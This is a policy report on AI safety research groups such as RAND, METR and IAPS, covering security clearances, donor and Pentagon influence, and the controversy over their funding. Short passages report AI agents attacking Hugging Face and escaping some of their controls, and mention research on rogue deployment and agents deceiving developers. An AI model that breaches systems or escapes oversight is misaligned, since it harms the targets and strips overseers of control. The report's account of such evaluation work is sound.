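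## Security clearances and access to classified information

The National Security Agency's tests of AI models under the 2026 executive order will be classified, so an AI safety group without clearances could not start helping right away even if the agency asked. To see classified information, a researcher outside government normally needs a personal security clearance, an employer with a facility clearance, and a work-related reason to see that particular information. RAND and IDA have these arrangements for their government contracts, but a gift to either organization mostly does not buy a share of that access.

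Under the rules in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, nonprofits, universities and recipients of federal grants count as "contractors" if they hold a facility clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies the rules for the Pentagon and many civilian agencies.

### Clearing an organization

An organization can't apply for its own facility clearance. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a federal agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the work must require access to classified information. The sponsor can act during bidding, before the organization has won the contract.

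Once DCSA approves the sponsorship, the organization submits a package of documents. According to DCSA's *Mitigation Process*, these include a certificate of foreign interests, which DCSA uses to judge how much foreign ownership, control or influence the organization is under. The organization must also exist under American law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of honest dealing.

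For an organization to hold a facility clearance, its senior manager, its security officer and the official who watches for insider threats all need personal clearances. DCSA can also require them for other officials with authority over the organization. IAPS has no board of its own, so leaders of its host, Rethink Priorities, would probably need clearances. Even with a facility clearance, an organization can't store classified documents until DCSA separately approves its safeguards.

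DCSA publishes no processing time for any of this. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete. *DCSA Implements Updated Facility Clearance Procedures* (2023) states that since March 2023, an applicant has had only one chance to fix a returned package before DCSA drops it from the queue.

The best available estimate comes from a vendor, Adamo Security. In *The process for a cleared company to sponsor a Facility Clearance*, the company says clearance usually takes three to eight months from sponsorship, though it has seen the process take more than a year. Three months looks optimistic for a new group because its leaders need their own clearances, which take longer than that on average. Three months would be more realistic if the leaders already had clearances or DCSA granted the group an interim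 one.

A facility clearance lasts only as long as an organization needs it, so DCSA can end a small group's clearance if the group loses its only classified contract.

### Clearing a person

Individuals can't apply for clearances themselves either. Under the eCFR rules for contractor employees, an employer may put forward only its own employees and consultants, and only as many as its classified work requires. It may not build up a "cache of cleared employees" for later use. So RAND can't use a donor's money to get clearances for 20 AI researchers and then look for classified projects to put them on.

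The employee fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check the answers, and the government decides whether to grant the clearance, a stage called adjudication. An employer can start the process before a new hire's first day if the person has accepted a written offer and will start within 45 days of being cleared.

Published waiting times vary a good deal, partly because they cover different people. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) explains that government-wide averages include large numbers of military recruits and differ significantly from those for contractors. The contractor averages are the ones that matter for RAND or METR, and ClearanceJobs reports these for the third quarter of fiscal 2026:

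| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

The government-wide figures are lower. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* gives 205 days for Top Secret clearances in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. For Secret clearances in the same quarter, one official report gave 104 days, and another published three months later gave 92 without mentioning the change.

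Older statistics also counted only the fastest 90 percent of cases. By that method, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for Top Secret investigations, compared with 97 in the table. The two figures don't cover quite the same people, but if they did, the slowest tenth would have averaged about 430 days. A small organization waiting for one important researcher to be cleared should allow for a very slow case.

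Official figures on how long clearances take may be wrong. *What DCSA Actually Does* reports that the Government Accountability Office found 86 percent of agencies' timeliness data inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20 percent. The wait may also grow, since DCSA's backlog rose from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

The council estimates that about 80 percent of people being vetted can start work before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting a government job doesn't necessarily give someone access to classified information, so an AI analyst might spend the first six months on unclassified work.

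### Need-to-know and donor-funded projects

Someone with a Top Secret clearance must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know" before reading Top Secret information. eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions* defines need-to-know as a determination, by someone who already holds the information, that the person requires it for work essential to a classified contract or program. An analyst with a clearance for an Air Force study has no right to see the NSA's files on Chinese AI laboratories. For some categories, including intelligence sources and methods, the responsible agency must also decide whether to grant access.

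The definition of a classified contract includes federal grants, but a gift from a private foundation such as Coefficient Giving does not create a need-to-know. A donor-funded study at RAND CAST therefore doesn't come with the access that RAND's FFRDC contracts provide. A researcher on such a study couldn't read classified material that answered their question, even if RAND stored it in the same building.

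RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) advertises a three-year post at CAST for which the ability to get a clearance is "preferred but not required," so CAST evidently has policy work that doesn't involve classified documents. Another RAND advertisement, for a job in Washington, requires applicants to be able to get a clearance.

A donor's project can still benefit from a center's classified work, most usefully through staff who also work for government clients. *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* describes an earlier RAND program that let fellows spend up to one day a week on client-sponsored research. A fellow who joined a classified project through the program would have a reason to get a clearance. The fellow could not use classified information in the donor's study, but might learn which questions the client was struggling with.

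Cleared colleagues can help without revealing classified information. They may know which office would use a study and whom to call there. If an agency wants to discuss the study at a classified meeting, RAND can send someone who is allowed in.

RAND's facility clearance, secure rooms and security staff matter most if an agency wants a classified follow-up to unclassified research. Suppose CAST publishes an unclassified study of how spies might steal an advanced AI model, and the NSA, a RAND client, asks for a version that uses its own intelligence. Once a contract is in place, RAND could assign analysts who already have the right clearances. A new organization with the same expertise would first have to go through the facility clearance process. The agency would pay for the classified version, and the donor who funded the original study might never be allowed to read it.

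### Fellowships and personnel loans

A donor can also fund fellows to work inside government, where the agency handles their clearances. No outside organization then has to maintain a facility clearance, and the fellows may see how officials make decisions.

RAND used part of its AI gifts for a technology policy training program. According to *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, the current version usually lasts six months, can be renewed for up to three years, and pays US fellows $40,000 to $200,000. Applicants must be able to get a US or UK clearance. But the average contractor waits about six and a half months for a Secret clearance, so a fellow who applied for one on the first day and whose fellowship wasn't renewed would probably leave before receiving it.

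RAND's *AI policy research resident* says that alumni of its older technology center went to the National Security Council, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, Congress and the American and British AI safety institutes. Others went to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. RAND doesn't say how many went to each, so a donor can't tell how common government jobs were among alumni.

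Horizon discloses slightly more. By the summer of 2025, it had more than 85 fellows and alumni. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles after their fellowships. That rate is high, but it includes think tank jobs, and many of these people presumably wanted policy careers already. A fellow might well need a clearance at past hosts such as the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, but most fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, another past host, wouldn't.

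Nonprofits can also lend staff to agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which is how CSET's Ben Buchanan joined the Biden White House. A loan can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. The Act covers FFRDCs by name, along with universities and nonprofits that offer research or advice to governments. A group that mainly campaigns for legislation might not qualify.

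An organization can lend staff to the government under the Act without being a large research center. The Federation of American Scientists uses the Act to place its Impact Fellows in federal agencies, and most of those fellows are its contractors rather than regular employees. A donor who wants AI specialists in government could copy that arrangement without founding a research organization.

A fellow who hopes for a permanent job at an intelligence agency may have to wait again. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* says the process takes 9 to 12 months on average after a conditional job offer, and that an existing clearance may not speed it up. By contrast, within the Department of Defense, DCSA takes about two days to move a currently vetted person between organizations.

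### Routes for an independent organization

An independent organization can get access to classified information through a contract with an agency or a subcontract under a company or research center that already has a facility clearance. RAND could bring METR into a classified project as a subcontractor and sponsor its clearance. Canary could not get its own facility clearance in its current form, because the rules require a joint venture to be a separate legal entity and Canary is a project shared by two organizations.

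A simpler option is for one researcher to become a consultant. RAND may request a clearance for a consultant who needs access for its classified work, and DCSA decides whether a self-employed consultant needs anything like a facility clearance. METR's engineers could thus work on a classified test without METR itself going through the facility clearance process, but the arrangement would give METR no right to the results.

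Hiring former officials saves time, but an independent group still needs a sponsor. If it hires a former NSA analyst, the analyst can't use their clearance there until the group has classified work and a facility clearance. Former officials are perhaps most valuable as the group's leaders, since DCSA has to clear the leaders before it can grant a final facility clearance.

An agreement to test AI models can also lead to access to classified information. Under the rules, any government "agreement" that requires classified information is a classified contract, even if it is unpaid. If an agency wanted METR to help design classified tests, it could sponsor METR for a clearance under such an agreement. The agency could also ask METR to run only unclassified tests and do the classified analysis itself, and METR would then need no clearance.

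It is hard to know which independent groups already have a facility clearance. Cleared organizations are not allowed to use the clearance to promote themselves, so a group may have one without mentioning it on its website. Job advertisements are probably the best public clue, because cleared organizations are allowed to say in them that a post requires a clearance.

### Example timelines

The examples below use the contractor averages for RAND and independent groups, and the government-wide Top Secret average for people who join agencies. Each example except the Horizon fellow's starts once a sponsor has agreed to act or an employer has classified work for the person.

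| Route | Example | Time until classified work |
|---|---|---|
| Job at RAND | RAND requests a Top Secret clearance when a new hire accepts the offer | 8 months |
| Cleared RAND analyst | The analyst moves to a new contract at the same level | Probably days |
| RAND fellowship | A fellow joins a Secret project on the first day | 6½ months |
| Horizon fellowship | The fellow applies in August 2026 and joins an agency a year later, which then requests a Top Secret clearance | About 19 months |
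| Personnel loan | An agency requests a Top Secret clearance when the loan begins | 7 months |
| Agency contract | Nobody at the group has a clearance; its leaders get theirs first, then its researchers | About 16 months |
| Subcontract | Some researchers need access during contract talks, so DCSA processes them alongside the leaders | About 8 months |
| Former officials | The group's leaders and researchers already have current clearances | 3 months or more |
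| Testing agreement | The agency keeps the classified part of the work | No clearance needed |

The Horizon example includes the year between applying and starting work. The notice Rutgers posted for its students has an August 30 deadline and is for people who can start by the following August. An agency would shorten the wait if it began vetting a fellow before the first day.

Waiting for a clearance could take up more than a quarter of a two-year personnel loan. A new group also needs time to find a sponsor, which the table does not include, and an agency with an urgent question may not want to wait that long.

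RAND's advantage is therefore largest when an agency needs an answer soon and RAND already has suitable people with clearances. Much of the advantage disappears if RAND has to hire an AI specialist who has never held a clearance, because the government will investigate that person at about the same speed wherever they work.

### What secrecy costs

The nondisclosure agreement has no end date. A signer who is unsure whether a fact is classified must check with an official before disclosing it. People with access to intelligence sources and methods sign a stricter agreement that requires them to submit relevant writing to the government for prepublication review, even after they leave.

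The penalties for skipping prepublication review can be severe. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up his earnings from a book about the fall of Saigon because he had not submitted it for review. The government did not argue that the book contained classified information.

Delay is likely to be the more common problem for an AI researcher. Someone who reads a classified assessment of a model's hacking skills and then writes a public paper on the same subject has to be sure which facts came from the assessment and which came from other sources. If the paper needs review, it may come out after the model it describes is obsolete. Classified contracts also usually bar contractors from releasing even unclassified information about the work without approval. METR already lets companies remove confidential details from some of its reports, and a classified contract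 would also give an agency the legal power to stop publication.

Classified research also has a smaller audience. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in was useful partly because other researchers, journalists and legislators could read it and argue with it. A classified version might have given the right official more detail, but nobody without access could have checked its reasoning. The House Science Committee's complaint that AI safety research escapes outside criticism would apply even more to research that most outsiders can't read.

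Limits on foreign staff may be a bigger problem for AI safety groups, many of which hire internationally. Noncitizens can sometimes get limited access to Confidential or Secret information, but not Top Secret. IDA's *Who Should Apply* lists US citizenship as a requirement for a fellowship aimed at recent graduates. An independent group that took on classified work might have to exclude some of its best researchers from meetings about that work.

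One solution is to do the classified work in a separate organization. AUECO's *How to become a cleared facility* (2022), a presentation for university export control officers, suggests that a university without a facility clearance could set up a nonprofit to hold one. An AI safety group could do the same, with American leaders at the cleared nonprofit and everyone else at the original organization. It would then have to pay for two administrations, and staff at the nonprofit could not discuss their classified work with staff at the original organization.

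DCSA also scrutinizes foreign money. METR would probably have to explain its work for European and British agencies, and other groups might have to explain gifts from Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian. These ties would not automatically rule out a clearance, since DCSA looks at the degree of foreign influence, and RAND itself has received money from Tallinn, Qatar's research council and the Danish defense ministry.

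### Questions that need classified information

Much of the research AI safety donors support does not require classified information. Alstott presented his six recommendations for controlling powerful AI at an open Senate hearing. RAND's 2024 study of biological attacks compared language models with the public internet. IAPS could develop ways to track exported chips without knowing what intelligence agencies had learned about smugglers, though that information might have improved the work.

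The confidential information that evaluators most need usually belongs to companies. METR's investigators had to read OpenAI's transcripts to learn why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a Top Secret clearance would not have given them access to those transcripts. In most cases, evaluators also need companies' permission to study how they train their models, what internal monitors catch, and whether safety tests work on unreleased systems.

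This evidence is lopsided, because work that depends on classified information is much less likely to become public. Some questions clearly require such information. To check whether an AI model gives correct instructions for designing a nuclear weapon, someone has to know the correct design, and US law restricts nearly all information of that kind. Researchers may also need intelligence reports to judge how close a foreign government is to stealing an American model, how far China's military relies on AI, or whether American forces are using a system in ways its developers never tested.

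The NSA's new tests may be the most important case in which AI safety groups need clearances. Outside evaluators who can't see the tests can't tell whether the 2026 order covers the right models. A few cleared specialists, at RAND or on loan to the NSA, would be enough to examine that question, and the rest of the field could continue publishing.

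## Who sets the research agenda: donors, government sponsors and researchers

Agencies that give researchers classified information can usually restrict what they publish. Money can also influence unclassified research. A donor to RAND may find that its gift paid for work on a subject it didn't have in mind. RAND's managers may avoid a question because the Pentagon would dislike the answer. And a small safety group that gets most of its income from one donor may avoid conclusions that could cost it the next grant.

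### Gifts that RAND's president allocates

Most of Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND were discretionary, so the donor did not choose the studies. Open Philanthropy made its October 2023 gift as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, but Jason Matheny put some of the money into RAND's graduate school and a new China center. Researchers there might study the Chinese navy as well as Chinese AI companies, and a graduate student might write a dissertation on hospital costs. A donor interested only in AI could have paid for a good deal of research on other subjects.

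Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have minded, since it made several more discretionary gifts. Perhaps it valued Matheny's judgment more than any particular project. A donor who did mind could do little about a discretionary gift except decline to make another.

These terms also protect RAND's researchers. A donor who doesn't choose the studies can't easily cancel one that seems likely to produce an unwelcome result, and RAND can point this out to an official who suspects donor influence. A gift for a specified project gives the donor more control but weakens this protection.

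As a compromise, a donor could restrict a gift to a broad subject, such as the security of advanced AI systems, and let RAND's researchers choose the studies. RAND could then report each year how much it had spent on each program. The agreement should also cover what happens to unspent money if RAND's president leaves, since a successor might care much less about AI.

### How the Pentagon decides what an FFRDC studies

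The government has far more control over an FFRDC's work than a donor has over a discretionary gift. Under the Department of Defense's instruction, a Pentagon office that wants a study writes a project description covering the study's aim, method, schedule and cost. The office must also explain why an FFRDC should do the work. It may consult the center's researchers while drafting the description, so they can help shape the question. The center's sponsor must then approve the project before it goes into a contract, mainly by checking that the work suits the center's expertise.

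Officials can use this process to influence research without changing any report. An official who suspects that a study would embarrass a favorite program can choose not to request it. Outsiders would probably never find out, because there would be no draft or canceled contract to discover.

The sponsor assesses the center every year on technical quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness. Officials might rate a study highly for quality but poorly for value if it exposes a serious problem they are responsible for. Each sponsoring agreement must describe a process for prepublication review, and the instruction sets no limits on what reviewers may ask authors to change.

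An FFRDC has some freedom to choose its own subjects. Its sponsor can let it do independent research that the sponsor knows about but does not direct, as long as the subject might matter to the department. An analyst at Project Air Force could use money for such research to study how an AI system might escape human control, even if no Air Force office had asked for the study yet.

The sponsor must review the center at least every five years, and in that review it also collects clients' evaluations, including any criticisms and what the center did about them. The sponsor can then recommend keeping the center, closing it, changing its areas of expertise or letting other organizations compete to run it.

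The review must also cover the center's objectivity and independence, but the office that judges them is the center's main customer. The under secretary for research and engineering must approve the result, which is one check on that office's power. RAND has run Project Air Force since 1946, so its managers may not worry much about an ordinary review. They would have more reason to worry if senior officials had already turned against RAND.

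### The cap on staff time

Congress also limits how much work the Pentagon can buy from its FFRDCs. It sets the limit in staff years, each equal to 1,810 hours of paid technical work, and includes a separate limit for study and analysis centers such as RAND's. The Pentagon divides the total among the centers' sponsors and can move staff years from one center to another during the year.

Demand is well above the cap. Gallo notes that defense officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that they had to defer some work to later years. The backlog gives a center some protection from an angry client, since other offices are waiting for its researchers. But sponsors also have to prioritize requests, and a question about AI systems that don't exist yet may well rank below one about next year's budget.

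The cap strengthens the case for private gifts to RAND. It applies only to work the Pentagon funds under an FFRDC contract, so a donor can fund an AI study elsewhere at RAND without counting against it. The two kinds of work may still compete for the same researchers. A donor who wants more AI research in total should probably pay for new hires, because paying for existing staff's time could just delay a government study.

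### What the auditors checked

In 2019 the GAO reviewed the Pentagon's five study and analysis centers, three of which RAND runs. According to Gallo, the GAO found that all five had conflict-of-interest policies and practices in line with federal rules and the department's guidance.

Those rules mostly cover outside interests. For example, a center's staff normally have to disclose any holding of more than $15,000 in a single company, so that a researcher with a large stake in a missile manufacturer doesn't advise the Army on which missile to buy. Disclosure also matters for AI research, since some specialists own shares in AI companies.

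Conflict-of-interest rules would not catch a researcher who softened a conclusion to please the Air Force. Project Air Force exists to work for the Air Force, so nobody would report that work as a conflict. To find such sponsor capture, auditors would have to compare drafts with published reports, ask researchers privately about projects they had dropped, and check how often a center's findings went against its sponsor's wishes.

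The Pentagon may be poorly placed to notice the problem itself. In 2022 the GAO found that the under secretary's office, which oversees the FFRDC program, did not receive yearly information on how well the centers were performing. The GAO was mainly concerned about duplicated work and misallocated money, but without that information the office is also unlikely to know whether a center's studies have become too agreeable.

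### Pentagon pressure since 2025

IDA has suffered the worst recent setback of any defense research center. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the civilian staff of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office from 118 to 30 and ended all its contractor support. By law, no weapon system can go into full production without that office's approval. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reports that the Pentagon terminated every task IDA was doing for the office. IDA's president, Norton Schwartz, told staff that IDA could not keep its workforce at the same size.

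Hegseth called much of the testing office's work redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. He does not appear to have criticized IDA's findings. IDA seems to have lost its contract because it worked for an office whose job was to find fault with weapons, and Hegseth wanted less of that work. IDA's leaders had known for months that the contract was at risk but thought they were unlikely to lose it.

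RAND has lost work too. IBTimes UK's *Hegseth's Pentagon Loses Over 40% of Sexual Violence Prevention HQ Staff* (2026) describes the reported cancellation of a five-year RAND study when the Pentagon's violence prevention headquarters had lost more than 40% of its staff. The study might have helped explain why estimated sexual assaults in the military had fallen sharply, and it might have made the staff cuts harder to defend.

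However, the Pentagon still buys other research from RAND. *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order* (Jamison, 2026) reports that RAND's National Defense Research Institute won a $452.5 million order for research, modeling and wargaming. That is more than six times what the institute spent on federally funded research in fiscal 2024, though the order presumably covers several years. An administration can evidently drop a subject it dislikes and keep funding other work at the same institution. RAND would have a financial reason to move toward the subjects the administration prefers, even if nobody asked it to change its conclusions.

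The administration has also made political loyalty an explicit test in its dealings with think tanks. In July 2025 the Pentagon began reviewing every event that outside organizations had invited its officials to. *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (Bertuca, 2025) quotes the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying the department would not lend its name to events that "run counter to the values of this administration." *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (Axios, 2025) reports that the department suspended participation in think tank events altogether. The policy covered only events, but a RAND manager could reasonably have wondered whether it would be extended to research contracts.

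Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (March 2026) covered a proposal to review the Pentagon's laboratories and FFRDCs for work that duplicates or competes with private industry. Eric Snelgrove, who contributed to the report behind the proposal, said private investors would probably not pay for a 20-year research project. Long-term AI research could therefore do fairly well in such a review, but a short policy study that a consulting firm could do would be harder to defend.

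Government sponsors sometimes drop an adviser without explaining why. In 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew its contract with JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government. The Federation of American Scientists reported that officials canceled the competition for a new contract two days before the old one expired and offered to pay for only one study. The department would not discuss its reasons. Advisers who don't know which report caused offense, or whether any did, may become cautious about every sensitive subject.

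### Could pressure reach donor-funded work?

Donors to RAND CAST fund work outside RAND's FFRDCs, but Pentagon sponsors can still object to that work, because the department's rules forbid a parent organization to take outside work that damages its FFRDC's credibility. Universities that run FFRDCs don't have to disclose their other activities, an exemption meant to protect academic freedom, but RAND doesn't get it even though it has a graduate school.

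Defense agencies supply nearly two-fifths of RAND's revenue. A manager who wanted to protect that income could discourage a donor-funded study before anyone at the Pentagon had objected to it or even heard of it.

One donor-funded RAND report, *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain, 2025), did disappear. It recommended ways to make conflict between the two countries less likely. Peter Richards, a longtime supporter who sits on the advisory board of the division that contains CAST, paid for it with a private gift. But the report came from RAND's National Security Research Division, which also works for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and US intelligence agencies.

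The authors wanted the United States to reject "absolute versions of victory" and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. They also suggested it say that it did not support Taiwanese independence or oppose peaceful unification. But they called China's goals "inimical to U.S. interests" and wanted to keep the prospect of a war over Taiwan as dangerous and uncertain for China as possible. Still, some officials in any recent administration would have objected to these recommendations.

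RAND promoted the report in its newsletter in October 2025. It later removed the text, and the report's web page now carries a notice that the report has been "withdrawn for further review." RAND gives no reason there. It explains in a general notice, *Publication Withdrawn*, that it withdraws work "in exceedingly rare cases," either to uphold its standards or for other reasons.

There seems to be no public evidence that the Pentagon asked for the withdrawal. RAND may have found a serious error that the report's two peer reviewers missed, had a dispute with one of the Chinese or American scholars who contributed, or worried about political criticism. The withdrawal doesn't show whether government pressure affects donor-funded work at RAND, but it does show that private funding doesn't guarantee that RAND will keep a report in circulation.

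A donor could reduce this risk in the gift agreement. RAND could promise to publicly explain why it withdrew any report the gift paid for, and to let the authors publish it elsewhere if RAND hadn't restored or corrected it within, say, six months. RAND might refuse, since it would not want authors to republish work it considered wrong. Copies of the China report are still online, but officials can no longer cite it as RAND's current work, which is a large part of what the donor was paying for.

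### Organizations with one main donor

Independent safety organizations don't have to satisfy a Pentagon sponsor, but many depend heavily on one private donor. The best figures on this dependence are for CSET, the Georgetown center. Public figures for the others give only a rough idea of how much they depend on one donor.

| Organization | Large donor | Size of the support |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Open Philanthropy | Roughly 82 to 95 percent of all gifts through 2023 |
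| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | A $36 million grant that supports its operations |
| METR | Audacious Project | About $17 million, or two years of METR's 2024 spending |
| IAPS | Open Philanthropy | About $3.7 million in grants in early 2024 |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy | $16 million in AI gifts in 2023, or about 3 percent of a year's revenue |

RAND looks the safest by far, but its low figure is a little misleading because Open Philanthropy's gifts must have supplied a much larger share of the budget for RAND's AI centers. RAND would survive if the donor stopped giving, but some researchers at those centers might have to find other projects.

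A donor with this much power can influence research without giving orders. A director who needs a grant renewed will probably propose work similar to what the donor has already praised, and staff will notice which projects get money. Losing donors' support can also force a group to close, as happened to the Center for AI Policy when its money ran out.

There is at least one detailed account of this kind of pressure at an organization that Open Philanthropy funded. It involves Rethink Priorities, the think tank that hosts IAPS, and concerns its work on wild animal welfare, not AI. When Open Philanthropy asked a researcher there for an opinion on a grant in that field, the researcher replied that donors should not fund many people to work on it. By the researcher's account, managers then said the reply was unacceptable because Open Philanthropy was a main funder of Rethink Priorities' own work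 in the field.

Rethink Priorities replied that its staff were free to disagree with donors and management, but it wanted advance notice if a researcher was going to suggest that a major funder cut support for one of its departments. With about 70 people, it also wanted to keep donors from mistaking one person's opinion for the organization's. It would not publish the researcher's skeptical articles under its own name, and said this decision had nothing to do with the funder. It did let the researcher finish them during working hours and encouraged publishing them elsewhere.

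Both accounts can be accurate, and the policy would still create a bias. A researcher could have praised the grant in half an hour, but one who wanted to criticize it would first have had to write an awkward message to senior managers, and might have decided not to bother. The donor would then have heard a more favorable view of the grant than its advisers held. The researcher remembered perhaps one such incident in four years, so they may have been rare, but there would be no record of people who quietly decided not to reply.

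Some fairly easy safeguards would help. An organization could publish its rules for talking to donors, so donors would know when managers might have filtered an opinion. It could also give staff the right to attach their own views to an official reply. Donors could ask for criticism in confidence and promise not to tell the researcher's employer. They could also commit money for several years and give a year's notice before stopping, so that a group has time to look for other funding.

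### What happened in nuclear policy research

The closest thing to a systematic study of these pressures comes from research on nuclear weapons policy. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) asked whether money from nuclear weapons contractors and from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence was partly responsible for the self-censorship and conformity that other scholars had complained of in that field.

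Egeland and Pelopidas examined the finances of some of the world's most influential foreign policy think tanks and conducted semi-structured interviews, which let them follow up on unexpected answers to prepared questions. Most of the think tanks were in Europe and the United States, but the sample also included some from China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. One person they quote managed sponsorships for a company that helps produce nuclear weapon systems.

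Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) describes the study's main finding as evidence that funders shape the foreign policy debate, with the nuclear industry influencing what think tanks produce and trying to silence its critics. Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that scholars, journalists and the public should be alert to conflicts of interest in think tank research, and argued in Inkstick that the first step should be greater openness about who pays for it.

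Interviews are a good way to study self-censorship, which leaves few written records, but they can't show how common it is. People with a complaint may be more willing to talk, and people who have adapted to a donor's views may not realize it. The financial data cover a single period, so they can't show whether a think tank changed its views after taking the money or got the money because the donor already liked its views. The researchers also had their own position on funding, since their program refuses money from parties with a stake in nuclear weapons.

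It is unclear how far the findings apply to AI safety. A missile maker profits directly if governments keep buying missiles, but most AI safety donors would not profit from stricter rules in the same way, though some have invested in AI companies. The think tanks sampled were also large and well known, and most presumably had many funders. A small safety group that gets nearly all its money from one foundation may face more pressure than they did.

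When Egeland and Pelopidas published their study, the MacArthur Foundation was one of only two large foundations active in nuclear policy, and it was leaving the field. They expected its departure to give arms companies and governments more influence. AI safety research also depends on a few large donors, and if one of them left, some groups might have to turn to AI companies or federal agencies for money.

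### What RAND, METR and IAPS have published

If funding strongly shaped research, we would expect RAND and the independent groups to treat sensitive subjects differently. Good subjects to compare are loss of human control over AI, limits on AI development, and international agreements.

The difference is clearest in research on loss of control. RAND lists eight research areas for CAST, and none is named for loss of control, though CAST's researchers could cover it under AI security or technology policy. It is a central subject at METR. In its report on agents inside AI companies, METR asked whether the agents could start a rogue deployment, and in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, it described agents that had already escaped some of their controls. RAND also works on the subject indirectly through Canary, where METR does most of the testing for autonomy.

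RAND has supported stronger limits on AI development than one might expect. In 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott told a Senate subcommittee that the government should be able to hold back models that independent assessors found unsafe. His position is close to what the Center for AI Policy wanted and goes further than the results IAPS highlighted for 2025, which were mostly about enforcing export controls on AI chips. METR's two 2026 reports focus on what AI agents did or could do, and mostly do not recommend legal limits.

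RAND has also written a good deal about international cooperation, usually as a matter of rivalry between states. RAND's August 2025 newsletter, *Reducing AI Risks*, considers whether artificial general intelligence would make conflict between the United States and China more likely or give them reasons to cooperate. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess a proposal called "mutually assured AI malfunction," under which any country that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, much as a country that launched a nuclear attack would expect retaliation.

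Mazarr was also lead author on the withdrawn China report, which proposed that the two countries step back from the most extreme efforts to undermine each other's technological progress. IAPS has worked on ways to track exported chips to help the United States enforce its export controls. On this subject, some RAND researchers were more conciliatory toward China than an independent group was. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Pentagon money always makes RAND hawkish, although RAND later withdrew the report.

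These publications are too few to show what each organization would avoid. Even a large and consistent difference between their publications might come from hiring. Suppose two analysts leave the same graduate program. One worries that AI agents will deceive their developers and joins METR, while the other is more interested in China's military and joins RAND. Each could spend ten years writing exactly what they believe, and their employers' publications would still look as if somebody had told them what to write.

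If managers or funders are blocking conclusions, a donor can demand stronger publication rights. Those rights won't help if nobody at the institution wants to study loss of control, and the donor would do better to pay for people who do. In practice the two problems are hard to tell apart, because researchers who expect interference may never apply, and those who run into it may leave.

Better evidence would come from checking whether researchers change their subjects or conclusions when they move between RAND and independent groups. Comparing government-funded and donor-funded work by the same RAND researchers would also help.

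## What happened when the funding ties became public

On December 16, 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI the same year RAND took more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy. Over the next three years, reporters, advocacy groups and Senator Ted Cruz raised similar complaints about CSET, Horizon and METR. None of these organizations seems to have lost a major contract or donor as a result, but the evidence is much better for RAND than for the others.

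### The Politico story

Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon had a recording of a meeting where RAND employees raised concerns about its AI work. Some employees worried that RAND was now being used to put effective altruists' ideas into policy. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) interviewed Bordelon two days after the story ran. Bordelon didn't think it was unusual for former officials like Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott to keep advising the White House from a think tank. He was more concerned about their links to effective altruism, which he associated with the leading AI companies and with a donor that was funding similar work across Washington.

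RAND maintained that Open Philanthropy's money did not influence the substance of its recommendations. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes a RAND spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, as saying that RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results. Bordelon answered that a donor can have influence without dictating anything. He said Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond a subject area, but it funded so many people that those who doubted the danger were reluctant to say so on the record. That is plausible but hard to check, because the people he had in mind would not give their names.

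Bordelon also described a suspicion that tech funders promote fears of catastrophe to distract policymakers from privacy, bias and copyright. He added that even critics thought most of the people involved were sincere. Biden's order is poor evidence for the distraction theory, since it also covered civil rights and workers.

The day before Politico's story, VentureBeat had published an article about RAND's report on protecting AI models from theft. VentureBeat's reporter then looked for connections and found that Open Philanthropy was among the donors behind the report and that all five authors had strong ties to effective altruism. Sella Nevo, one of the five, replied that this should surprise nobody, because until recently effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI security. He said anyone who had spent long in the field had probably met some of them, and he objected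 to Politico's "conspiratorial tone."

In the reply, Nevo explains how specialists in a small field come to know each other, but does not say whether RAND sought advice from outside that circle before advising the White House.

### The ties to Anthropic

The charges were more persuasive because some of the donors had invested in an AI company. According to the Washington Examiner, Dustin Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. He moved his stake to his charity in 2025.

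After the transfer, Moskovitz no longer profits personally from that stake if a regulation helps Anthropic, but his charity still can, and it could then make more grants. Critics can therefore still say that some AI safety funding depends on the success of a company that the recipients study or want governments to regulate.

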